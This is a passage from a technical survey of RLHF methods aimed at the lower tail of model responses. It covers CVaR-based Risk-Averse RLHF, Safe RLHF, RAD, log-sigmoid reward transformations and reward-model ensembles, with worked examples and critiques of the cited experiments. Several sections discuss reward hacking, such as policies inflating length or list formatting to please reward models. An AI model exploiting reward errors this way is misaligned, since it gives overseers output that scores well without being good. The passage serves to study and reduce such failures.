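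Pre-PPO performed worse when the researchers kept the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of new prompts instead of the lowest 10%. They concluded that good training prompts are scarce. They also cite Gao and colleagues, who found that overly difficult examples hindered DPO and therefore removed them.

One way to avoid training on prompts where the policy can't improve is to select prompts by regret, the difference between the best achievable score and the policy's score. If the best possible response to an unanswerable question scores −3 and the policy already achieves that, the regret is 0. If the policy scores 1 on another prompt but could score 4, the regret is 3. A method that targets the lowest score would choose the first prompt, while one that targets the highest regret would choose the second. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves its regret unchanged, so regret is also unaffected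 when the reward model's zero point shifts from prompt to prompt.

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) use regret to guard against errors in the reward model. They report that this approach is less overcautious than methods that target the worst-case score, and that it protects better against over-optimisation. They don't test whether regret identifies neglected groups of prompts.

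Before giving low-scoring prompts more weight in training, a team can check a sample of them. For each prompt, it can draw 64 responses from the policy and have people judge the few that score highest, along with some chosen at random. If the good responses score higher than the bad ones, extra training can reinforce them. If they score lower, the team needs to correct the reward model first. If people find no good responses, the prompt may need a human-written answer, clearer wording or removal from the training set.

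## Training against the worst outcomes

Giving lagging prompts more weight is an indirect way to improve the worst responses. Risk-averse methods, which use risk measures from finance, target those responses directly. These methods train the policy on its lowest-scoring responses, on the CVaR of its rewards, or under a limit on the whole distribution of harm in its responses. Researchers report that all three approaches improve the worst responses, but they mostly measure the improvement with the same model that supplied the training signal.

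### Keeping only the lowest-scoring responses

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) introduces Risk-Averse RLHF, which changes one step of standard RLHF. As usual, the policy answers each prompt in a batch once, and the reward model scores the responses. The algorithm then keeps only the lowest-scoring responses, and PPO uses them to update the policy and the value model.

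A policy that trained only on failures from the start would see few examples of what to do instead. The researchers therefore begin with a policy fine-tuned on positive examples, train it on full batches for a while, and then gradually keep fewer responses. After iteration i₀, the last one with a full batch, the number kept from a batch of B at iteration i is

B₀ = ⌈ B · max( α, 1 − K · (i − i₀) ) ⌉, where K = (1 − α) / ( ⌈ρM⌉ − i₀ )

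Here α is the final fraction kept, M is the number of iterations, ρ is the fraction of the run after which the shrinking ends, and the brackets mean rounding up. For example, with a batch of 128 responses, α = 0.4, M = 100, ρ = 0.95 and full batches up to iteration 30, K is 0.6/65, or about 0.0092. The algorithm keeps 93 responses at iteration 60 and 52 from iteration 95 on.

Suppose a batch has five responses with scores of −4, 0, 1, 1 and 2. With α at 0.4, Risk-Averse RLHF trains on only the two lowest-scoring responses, −4 and 0. Their mean is −2, so if the value model has learned to predict about −2, the response that scored 0 has an advantage of about +2 and becomes more likely. Ordinary training uses all five responses, whose mean is 0, so the same response would have no advantage and the update would make the three higher-scoring responses more likely.

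The textbook CVaR gradient, which Chaudhary and colleagues start from, is even harsher. It weights each response in the tail by its score minus the α quantile, which is 0 here. The response scoring −4 gets a weight of −4 and the one scoring 0 gets a weight of 0, so neither is reinforced. Switching to PPO lets the policy learn from the better responses within the tail.

Ranking a whole batch also assumes that scores for different prompts are comparable. That is reasonable in these experiments, where the reward comes from a sentiment or toxicity classifier, but less safe with a reward model trained on pairs of responses. For example, if half of a batch came from HH-RLHF and half from Arena Human Preference, HH-RLHF responses would probably fill the lowest 40%, however good they were, because of the large gap Chang and colleagues found between the two collections.

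### Results on film reviews and toxic comments

Most of the experiments used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In one task, the policy saw the opening of a film review and had to continue it with positive sentiment. In the other two, it had to continue online text without toxicity. The table gives the mean score for difficult prompts, where higher is more positive or less toxic:

| Policy | Film reviews | Jigsaw comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
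|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

The last two rows are averages over three training seeds. On film reviews, the results varied a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.37 for RLHF and 0.51 for Risk-Averse RLHF. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the largest gain in the table is also the least certain. On the toxicity tasks, the standard deviations were below 0.08, and the gains are probably not due to chance.

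For these figures, Chaudhary and colleagues chose the difficult prompts by scoring the prompts themselves, and the film-review column covers those that scored −2.5 or lower. The comparison is fair because both policies face the same prompts and neither policy's luck affects the selection. But the figures are averages over the lowest-scoring prompts, not the CVaR of the responses, so they can still hide bad responses.

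For the toxicity tasks, the cutoff was a prompt score of +5 or lower. This may be a loose definition of a tail, because untrained GPT-2's responses to all the RealToxicityPrompts test prompts averaged only 3.58.

A bigger problem is that, on film reviews and Jigsaw comments, the same classifier supplied the training reward and scored the test outputs. The results therefore show that the policy learned to raise that classifier's score on difficult prompts, but not that it wrote better text. The paper doesn't specify which model supplied the training reward for RealToxicityPrompts.

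One of the paper's examples shows the difference. The prompt is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and breaks off after the words "The acting". The risk-averse policy continues "was fantastic and I loved", which raises the score from −2.99 for the prompt to +0.69. That is what the task rewards, but it makes the review incoherent. Ordinary RLHF's continuation scores −1.50 and is also incoherent.

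The paper uses perplexity to argue that the text remains coherent. On film reviews, perplexity rose only from 44.3 under RLHF to 47.4 under the new method. But the researchers calculated it on a fixed set of real positive reviews, so it measures how well each policy predicts those reviews, not whether the policy's own answers to hostile prompts make sense.

They also trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on the film reviews. The mean for difficult prompts rose from −1.51 under RLHF to −1.11, and perplexity rose from 22.1 to 23.0. They used a single seed, a batch size of 8 and about 70% of the training data. To save memory, they used a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference policy.

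More surprisingly, the average over all prompts also rose, from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J and from 4.29 to 4.58 on RealToxicityPrompts. A method that targets the tail shouldn't raise the average more than ordinary RLHF does if both are trained to completion under the same penalty, so ordinary RLHF may have needed more training.

The KL penalty may also have been weaker. Training adjusts β to keep the KL divergence near a target, but Risk-Averse RLHF measures the divergence only on the responses it keeps. Training tends to make low-scoring responses rarer, so their log ratios are lower than average. The measured divergence would then be too small, β would fall, and the policy could move further from the reference policy than the target allows. A comparison at equal KL divergence, measured on all responses, would test this explanation.

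### One policy for many levels of risk

Risk-Averse RLHF requires a separate training run for each α. Liu and colleagues propose a risk-conditioned method that trains a single policy, with α as an input alongside the prompt. Someone could choose a cautious setting for medical questions and a looser one for fiction without retraining.

Their objective is the CVaR of the responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts and values of α. To train on it, they use a formula that defines CVaR without sorting anything:

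CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − E[ max(0, η − Z) ] / α }

Here Z is the reward and η is a threshold. Raising η slightly raises the first term by the same amount, while the second term grows only through rewards below η, so the slope of the whole expression is 1 − P(Z < η)/α. The slope is positive while less than a fraction α of the rewards lies below η and negative once more than α does, so the expression is largest at the α quantile. There, the average shortfall below η, divided by α, equals η minus the mean of the worst fraction α of rewards. Subtracting it from η leaves that mean.

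For the scores −4, 0, 1, 1 and 2 with α at 0.4, the worst two average −2. The formula gives the same answer:

| Threshold η | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η − average shortfall / 0.4 | −2.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −3 |

The maximum is flat between 0 and 1 because exactly 40% of the scores are at or below 0.

A small network learns to predict the threshold η from the prompt and α. With α at 0.1, each response scoring above η pushes the prediction up by one unit and each response below pushes it down by nine, so the prediction settles where one response in ten falls below it. The network learns from many prompts, which helps when a single prompt has too few responses to estimate its worst 10% directly.

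The policy update also treats successes differently. In the example, with η at 0.5 and the KL terms left out, the response scoring −4 has a training weight of −10.75, the 0 has −0.75, and the other three have 0.5 each. These weights average −2, which is the CVaR. A standard policy-gradient method subtracts this average, so the three best responses get +2.5 each. They therefore become more likely, but the update doesn't distinguish the 2 from the 1s.

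#### Pooled tails and tails for each prompt

Liu and colleagues describe Risk-Averse RLHF as optimising the CVaR for each prompt, but its published algorithm ranks single responses to many prompts. The three prompts from the first section show why this matters. Prompt P had scores of 4, 4 and −5, Q had three 1s, and R had three −2s.

With α at one third, a pooled method trains on the −5 and two of the −2s, while a per-prompt method trains on the −5 from P, a 1 from Q and a −2 from R. Adding 6 to all of R's scores changes nothing about the responses, but the pooled method then drops R and trains on two of Q's 1s instead. The per-prompt method selects the same responses as before, so it is safer when prompts have arbitrary offsets. However, it selects no more responses from R than from the other prompts, even though every response in R may be poor.

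#### A weakness in the objective

The reward in this objective is the penalised one, r − β · log( π / π_ref ). As an earlier section explained, every response to a prompt has the same penalised reward, β · log Z(x), under the ideal policy of ordinary RLHF, so that policy's CVaR is also β · log Z(x) at every α. No policy can do better, because a CVaR never exceeds the mean, and the mean penalised reward can't exceed β · log Z(x). In principle, then, the policy that ordinary RLHF aims for is already the best one at every level of risk.

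In the earlier example, two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and score 1 and 0. With β at 0.5, the ideal policy writes the worse one 12% of the time, and both have a penalised reward of 0.72. If a more cautious policy wrote the worse one only 5% of the time, the worse one's penalised reward would rise to 1.15 and the better one's would fall to 0.68, which would put the better response in the tail.

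The result is different if CVaR applies to the score but not to the KL penalty. With α at 0.4, the best policy in this example writes the worse response only 0.7% of the time.

Real training never reaches the ideal policy. It stops early, its gradients are noisy, and all prompts share the same parameters. An objective that concentrates on the tail can still help under these limits. But any difference between values of α must come from the limits, and it could shrink as training improves.

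#### What the experiments found

The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model. The best way to supply α was to add five sets of attention parameters and have a small network mix them according to α. The added sets increase the model's size by about 1%. Writing α into the prompt worked less well.

Liu and colleagues trained the policy at α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at values in between. The table compares it with policies trained by Risk-Averse RLHF for a single α. The safety scores are harmfulness costs with the sign reversed, and the film scores are probabilities of positive sentiment.

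| Policy | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On film reviews, the policies trained for a single α involve a trade-off. The cautious one scores much higher in the worst 20% but 0.10 lower in the worst 80%. The risk-conditioned policy matches the better of the two at each level. On the safety task, the cautious policy scores higher in both columns, so there was no visible trade-off.

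On film reviews, the standard deviations over five seeds are around 0.2 to 0.26, far larger than the gaps between the leading policies. For the untrained model, the paper gives the same four standard deviations on all three of its tasks (0.09, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.16), which looks like a mistake in the table because the scores are on different scales.

Liu and colleagues also had another language model, Gemma 4 31B, rate the responses for safety. On the safety task, Risk-Averse RLHF policies trained separately for each tested α won 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons with the risk-conditioned policy, so the single policy seems to do slightly worse. The untrained model won none. These comparisons don't include ordinary RLHF, and the policy trained at α = 0.9 is only a rough substitute for it. The researchers also report that one risk-conditioned policy performs about as well as separate ones for the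 larger Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Limits on the cost of responses

Some teams separate harm from helpfulness instead of combining them in one score. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on judgements of harm. The policy then maximises the usual objective under a limit on its mean cost:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ), subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ τ

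Here c is the cost and τ is the limit. During training, a multiplier on the cost grows while the policy's mean cost exceeds the limit. Because the limit applies only to the mean, when τ is −10 a policy passes even if 5% of its responses have a cost of 85, as long as the other 95% have a cost of −15.

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), the method that Chittepu and colleagues propose, replaces the mean with a comparison of whole distributions. The aim is for the trained policy's costs to be lower than the reference policy's at every quantile. In practice, the constraint adds up the improvements:

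average over q of max( 0, Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q) ) ≥ κ

Q_ref and Q_π are the cost quantiles of the two policies, pooled over all prompts, and κ was 10 in the experiments.

This is weaker than dominance, because quantiles where the cost rose count as zero. Suppose costs fall by 12 at the lowest 90% of quantiles and rise by 50 at the top 10%. The left-hand side is 10.8, so the policy passes even though its worst outcomes are much worse. Its mean cost falls by only 5.8, so a constraint that required the mean to fall by 10 would reject it.

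More generally, the left-hand side equals the fall in the mean plus any gaps in the wrong direction, so every policy whose mean cost falls by κ satisfies the constraint. With all quantiles weighted equally, RAD's constraint is therefore looser than the mean-cost constraint it replaces. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of lower risk depends on the wrong-direction gaps disappearing, and report that these typically approach zero near the end of training.

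#### Weighting the quantiles

The method becomes more useful when high-cost quantiles count for more. Multiplying each gap by a weight w(q) connects the constraint to a family of statistics called spectral risk measures:

ρ_w = average over q of w(q) · Q(q)

The weights average 1 and never decrease as the cost rises. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight evenly on the worst fraction gives CVaR. Other choices emphasise the tail but still count everything else. If the five scores from earlier change sign and become costs, they are −2, −1, −1, 0 and 4:

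| Weighting | Share of weight on each cost, lowest to highest | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, w = 1 | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0 |
| Linear, w = 2q | 4%, 12%, 20%, 28%, 36% | 1.04 |
| Power, w = 3q² | 0.8%, 5.6%, 15.2%, 29.6%, 48.8% | 1.73 |
| CVaR of the worst 40% | 0%, 0%, 0%, 50%, 50% | 2 |

The difference between two policies' spectral risks is the weighted sum of gaps in one direction minus the weighted sum of gaps in the other. If the gaps in the wrong direction are zero, meeting the weighted constraint lowers that spectral risk by at least κ.

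During training, a response earns a bonus for each cost quantile it falls at or below. The bonus is proportional to how much lowering that quantile would help meet the constraint. The exact gradient of a quantile also divides by the density of costs around it, but Chittepu and colleagues omit this division because the density is unknown. On a bell curve, the density at the 95% quantile is about a quarter of that at the median, so the approximation gives the tail about a quarter of the relative influence it should have. The weights can compensate for this, but weights chosen for CVaR may not optimise CVaR exactly.

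#### RAD compared with a limit on mean cost

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each method on BeaverTails, a dataset of helpfulness and harm judgements. After supervised fine-tuning, the cost model rated 55% of responses as safe. The table shows its ratings after the final stage. It also shows the results of an independent comparison, in which GPT-4o-mini chose the less harmful response to prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. All figures are averages over three seeds.

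| Method | Safe according to the cost model | HarmBench: wins to losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | n/a |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% to 39.8% |
| RAD, 90% quantile only | 88% | 39.6% to 31.8% |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34.2% to 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang (an actuarial weighting) | 96% | 24.7% to 25.5% |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30.4% to 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28.0% to 19.9% |
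| RAD, CVaR of the worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% to 24.9% |

Raising the share of safe responses from 93% to 97% cuts the share of unsafe ones by more than half, from 7% to 3%. But the paper's claim that RAD models consistently produce more safe responses is too strong, since two of the seven versions did no better than Safe RLHF. The equal-weights result is what you would expect from a constraint looser than a limit on the mean.

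The cost model that produced the ratings in the middle column also guided the training. The CVaR version had the best ratings from that model, but in GPT-4o-mini's comparisons it led Safe RLHF by only 3.7 points, and the standard deviations of its win and loss rates were 7.8 and 6.6 points. The power and exponential versions, which both keep some weight on ordinary outcomes, have better independent support, with leads of about 10 and 8 points.

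Safe RLHF also used a different training algorithm, PPO with a value model, whereas RAD used a simpler method that compares two responses to each prompt. Some of RAD's advantage may come from that difference. The weighted and equal-weights versions share an algorithm, so comparing them avoids this problem, but the equal-weights version varied by 5 points between seeds on the cost model's ratings.

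### The costs of caution

A smaller tail gives the policy fewer responses to learn from. With a batch of 128 and α at 0.05, Risk-Averse RLHF would update on seven responses, and an average over seven is about 4.3 times as noisy as one over 128. At α = 0.4, a team would have to generate 320 responses and discard 192 to keep 128 for each update.

Learning a threshold doesn't avoid this. Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error of the threshold's gradient that grows as 1/α², so lowering the smallest α from 0.4 to 0.1 multiplies the bound by 16. Most of the bound depends on the number of prompts in the batch, so sampling more responses to the same prompts barely lowers it.

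Caution can also make responses less useful. Suppose one policy scores 3 half the time and 0 the other half, and another always scores 1.4. The first has the higher mean, 1.5, but the mean of its worst half is 0, so a risk-averse objective ranks the second higher. That ranking may suit medical advice but not brainstorming. In the RAD experiments, the reward model rated the CVaR, linear and single-quantile versions less helpful than Safe RLHF, and the other four about as helpful. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so it can't show whether a policy has started to refuse harmless ones.

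Evidence on diversity is thin. Chaudhary and colleagues report almost no loss, measured by how rarely words and phrases repeat relative to the length of the text. On film reviews, the score for single words was 0.887 under RLHF and 0.874 under their method, and the scores for two- and three-word phrases hardly changed. But a policy that wrote nearly the same cheerful sentence after every prompt could still score well. Comparing several responses to the same prompt would be a better test.

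Risk-averse training relies heavily on the reward model's lowest scores, as does giving extra weight to lagging prompts, and some of those scores belong to good responses. A larger α doesn't avoid this. In the earlier audit example, good responses make up 40% of the lowest 5% of scores and 72% of the lowest 25%.

Relying on the lowest scores can also help, because it gives the policy less incentive to exploit errors among the highest ones. With the earlier reward model that reversed the ranking of the better half of responses, ordinary training reached an average quality of only 0.60. A policy that just avoided the lower half and treated the rest equally would average 0.75. But if the reward model reversed the ranking of the worse half instead, a policy that avoided the lowest-scoring tenth would stop writing responses with a quality between 0.4 and 0.5 and keep writing the worst ones.

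It makes sense to have people rate low-scoring responses before choosing α, to check that the scores rank them roughly correctly. Liu and colleagues know of no accepted rule for setting α, and note that other fields rely on regulation or on trying several values. They also suggest a stronger test of the trained policy, in which people rate several responses to each prompt and the researchers average the worst of those ratings. None of the three papers includes such a test.

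## Changing the reward so that low scores count for more

Risk-averse methods change which responses the algorithm learns from, or add a constraint. A simpler option is to change only the reward. If a one-point improvement adds more reward for a poor response than for a good one, ordinary PPO should improve poor responses more. Some methods transform the scores nonlinearly, while others combine several scores for the same response. Most of them act mainly on the upper tail, and few of the papers measure the lower tail.

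### Flattening the top of the scale

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the score r with

u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) )

Here r_ref is the score of a good-enough response to the same prompt, and z is the response's score minus r_ref. The slope of u, which is the rate at which the reward rises with the score, is σ(−z). It is 0.95 when the response is 3 points below the reference, 0.5 when they are level, and 0.05 when the response is 3 points above. Improving a response from −3 to −2 therefore adds 0.92 to the reward, while improving one from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. Subtracting r_ref also removes the arbitrary constant in the prompt's scores.

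The formula comes from defining a good response as one that a reader would prefer to the reference response. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a response is good with probability σ(z). The policy should write what the reference policy would write if it kept only good responses, so training should multiply each response's probability under the reference policy by σ(z). The ideal RLHF policy multiplies that probability by exp(u/β), which equals σ(z) when β is 1 and u is log σ(z).

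Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With β at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds in favour of the better response by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably distinguish two such responses.

Flattening the top does not shrink the lower tail by itself. Suppose the reference policy writes a bad response (z = −3) 20% of the time, an adequate one (z = 0) 60% of the time and an excellent one (z = 3) 20% of the time. The ideal policies are:

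| Reward | β | Bad | Adequate | Excellent | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2 | 2.9% | 38.9% | 58.2% | 0.40 |
| Transformed score | 2 | 6.6% | 64.0% | 29.4% | 0.08 |
| Transformed score | 0.52 | 0.2% | 46.4% | 53.4% | 0.40 |

At the same β, the transformed reward leaves more than twice as many bad responses as the raw score, because it never widens the gap between two responses' scores. But it also moves the policy much less, and lowering β until the KL divergence matches that of the raw score nearly eliminates the bad responses. In their helpfulness runs, Wang and colleagues used β values of about 0.02 to 0.14 with transformed scores and 0.09 to 0.29 with raw ones. A team that adopts the transformation but keeps its old β could end up with a longer lower tail than before.

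#### What the experiments found

They trained PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The reward models had 220 million parameters. They set r_ref for helpfulness to an estimate of the 85% quantile of the supervised policy's scores on each prompt, and for harmlessness to the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that".

At every KL divergence tested, the policy trained on the transformed reward beat the supervised policy more often than the one trained on the raw reward did. This was true whether the judge was a larger reward model or a prompted PaLM 2 model. The policy was also less likely to format answers as lists or tell users to consult a professional, two habits the raw reward had encouraged.

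Both parts of the formula mattered. Subtracting r_ref without the log-sigmoid made no difference, because that leaves the ideal policy unchanged. Using the log-sigmoid with a reference of 0 for every prompt gave worse results than using raw scores.

Wang and colleagues examined the lower tail by comparing histograms of scores from policies with about the same KL divergence, after subtracting each prompt's median score under the supervised policy. The transformed reward left fewer very low scores and fewer very high ones. But they don't give a quantile or a count, and the scores in the histogram come from the reward model used in training. When they checked those scores against the larger reward model, the improvement was clearest among high-scoring responses, so the independent evidence is stronger for the upper tail.

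The choice of reference also limits which failures the method can fix. Suppose every response to a prompt scores −2. The 85% quantile is also −2, so z is 0 and the slope is 0.5, the same as on a prompt where every response is excellent. The method gives extra weight to occasional failures on prompts the policy can already answer well, but not to prompts it always answers poorly. A fixed reference, like the stock refusal, avoids this problem.

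#### Combining two rewards

The transformation is also useful when a policy must be both helpful and harmless. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each quality, and another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same sum, because the second response's harmlessness makes up for its poor helpfulness. Transforming the scores before adding them reduces this compensation, and with β at 1 it favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. If readers judge the two qualities independently, the transformed sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in both ways. In the experiments, adding transformed scores produced more responses that beat the supervised policy's median on both qualities.

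### Penalties for very low scores

Later work has tried other curves. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the sigmoid itself rather than its logarithm, and averages it over several reference responses. The reward is then the predicted probability that the response beats a reference response. This stays between 0 and 1, which helps to keep training stable, but it flattens the bottom of the scale as well as the top:

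| Score minus reference | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the log-sigmoid | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Slope of the sigmoid | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid both discourage the policy from pursuing extremely high scores, but they treat low scores differently. With the sigmoid, improving a terrible response barely raises the reward until the response is close to the reference, while the log-sigmoid keeps rewarding improvement in even the worst responses. For example, one policy might always have a 50% chance of beating the reference, while another has a 95% chance on half of its responses and a 5% chance on the rest. The sigmoid gives both policies the same average reward, but the log-sigmoid gives the first an average of −0.69 and the second −1.52.

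*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) uses a curve from economics to transform rewards, with diminishing returns above a threshold and an adjustable penalty below it. The threshold can differ between kinds of reward, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. With a reward model trained on pairs, it would also need to differ between prompts, because the scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. A fixed reference of 0 has the same problem.

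*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) comes closest to testing such a penalty on the lower tail. As a baseline, it subtracts from the reward a term that grows exponentially as the score falls, and it measures how often outputs score below 5. In preliminary tests on a model with 135 million parameters, a flat penalty on every output below a threshold worked about as well as the exponential one. A threshold of 3 reduced the share of outputs scoring below 5 more than a threshold of 5 did.

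The paper also argues that a reward transformation will probably stop helping once bad responses become rare, because the policy seldom samples them. If one response in 10,000 is bad, a batch of 128 has about a 1.3% chance of containing one. The other batches have nothing to penalise, however severe the penalty. The same limit applies to the log-sigmoid and every other curve here.

### Penalising disagreement about one response

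A single score can't show disagreement between readers. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) instead describes a reward model that predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, of the ratings a response might receive. It does this separately for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and safety. A second network then weights the attributes based on the prompt.

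To turn the distribution into a reward, he uses a utility that falls steeply at low ratings:

utility = E[ −e^(−λr) ]

Here r is a rating drawn from the predicted distribution, and λ sets the degree of caution. Suppose all raters would give one response 0.6, while half would give a second response 1.0 and the rest would give it 0.2. Both responses average 0.6, but with λ at 2, the first has a utility of −0.30 and the second −0.40, the same as a response that everyone rates 0.45.

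This distribution describes opinions about a single response, so its low end is different from the lower tail of the policy's responses. Suppose a policy writes ten responses, and everyone agrees that nine deserve 0.8 and one deserves 0.1. Opinions about each response have no spread, but one response in ten is terrible. The utility still helps a little here, because it is steeper at 0.1 than at 0.8 and so acts like the curves above. But its distinctive effect is to discourage responses that divide readers.

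It can also miss some of the risk it is meant to catch, because the model combines attributes by averaging their quantiles. If a response is certain to get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the two count equally, every combined quantile is 0.5. The prediction then shows no spread, so the low safety score reduces the response's average but adds no further penalty.

On RewardBench, the quantile model scored 91.2%, slightly ahead of the 90.8% scored by ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts single numbers. Dorka then trained two policies with 8 billion parameters, a cautious one with the utility as its reward and another with the average predicted rating. By the end of training, the cautious policy had higher predicted quantiles from 5% to 25% and a similar average.

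He concludes that the cautious policy writes fewer extremely poor responses, but he didn't count them. The quantiles describe how the reward model predicts people would rate a response, and the same model supplied the training reward. A direct test would compare the lowest scores from each policy and then have people read the responses that received them. He compared only one policy of each kind, so the difference could also come partly from chance.

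### Taking a cautious view of several scores

Reward models can also disagree because some of them are wrong. An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. Suppose an ensemble of five models gives a response scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3. The mean is 1, the median is 2 and the minimum is −3. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives −1.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that links several of these rules:

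r̃(x, y) = −β · log E[ e^(−r/β) ]

Here the average is over the possible scores for one response, and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. For the five scores, the result is 0.78 with β at 10, −1.42 with β at 1 and −2.84 with β at 0.1. As the penalty weakens, the reward falls from close to the mean to close to the minimum. This makes sense because a policy under a weaker penalty can move further from the reference policy, which gives it more opportunity to exploit a mistaken score.

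"Worst case" here means the lowest score that any of the reward models gives a response, not the worst response. If all five models give a response −4, every rule gives it −4. Taking the minimum changes the reward only where the models disagree. It is mainly useful for lowering a score that one model has wrongly inflated, so it addresses poor responses hidden among the high scores.

#### Training on the minimum

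Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, use one reward model with five output heads. Each head predicts a score and how uncertain it is. The reward is

w · (score from the most confident head) + (1 − w) · (lowest of the five scores)

Versions of Llama 3 8B were trained with different values of w and tested on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language understanding. After 800 steps, average accuracy was 2.42% higher with w at 0.4 than with the most confident head alone, and 2.03% higher with w at 0.6.

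In a separate comparison, training on the lowest of the five scores beat training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Training on the lowest score progressed more slowly at first on some tasks, but performance kept improving, while training on the highest eventually made performance worse. The researchers suggest that a prompt usually has several good answers, so a policy can still do well if the reward model underrates one of them, whereas overrating a bad answer trains the policy to produce it.

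They also gave the policy random rewards to see what would happen if the reward model failed completely. Performance fell least with a constant reward, more with the minimum of five random numbers, and most with single random numbers. Part of the reason is that the minimum varies less than a single number, so it changes the policy less. For five independent draws from a bell curve, the minimum's standard deviation is about two-thirds that of a single draw. The minimum also did better than the maximum, but lower variation can't explain that, since the maximum of five such draws varies just as little.

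These results are all benchmark averages. They support caution about high scores, but Yan and colleagues don't report whether the worst responses improved.

#### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much protection an ensemble gives. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 responses was best.

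Ensembles built from different pretraining runs worked best. With the largest reward models, the summaries of Reddit posts that these ensembles selected beat the supervised policy's in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that differed only in its fine-tuning seeds and an average of 85.3% for single models. Taking the minimum score was generally worse than the other ways of combining scores, although cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with smaller models on this task.

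This seems to conflict with Yan and colleagues' results, but they compared the minimum mainly with the maximum and with a single head. When they tested the mean, its results fell between those of the minimum and the maximum. The studies also used different models, tasks and measures, so neither shows which rule is best in general.

Taking the minimum across reward models only works if their scores share a common zero. If one of five models happens to add −5 to its score for every response to a prompt, it will supply the minimum every time, and the other four will have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

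Even the best ensembles tested missed some forms of reward hacking. The share of helpful responses formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for summary quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Every model in the ensemble gave high scores to responses with these features, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

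A standard formula shows why adding models has limits. If each model's error has variance s², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error over n models is

s² · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

With five models and no correlation, the variance falls to 20% of its original value. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 60%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking by bringing the combined score closer to the true reward. However, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that using different seeds or models doesn't guarantee different errors on the responses the policy learns to produce during optimisation. It adds that estimating the shared error requires information from outside the ensemble. One source would be human ratings of responses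 on which all the models agree.

How the models differ also affects how much compute an ensemble needs. Heads on a shared language model, like Yan and colleagues' five, add little compute but have much in common. According to the review of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles that adapt the underlying model with LoRA, which adds small sets of parameters, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of simple output heads.

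*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) makes the policy more cautious where the reward is uncertain, and this lowered the chance that a trained policy does worse overall than the reference policy. That risk concerns a tail of training runs rather than a tail of responses. A method could make every run beat the reference policy on average while each resulting policy still failed on 1% of prompts.

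*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes finding the parts of a reward model that handle rare inputs and strengthening them with extra training, but reports no experiments.

### Changing how the policy picks an answer

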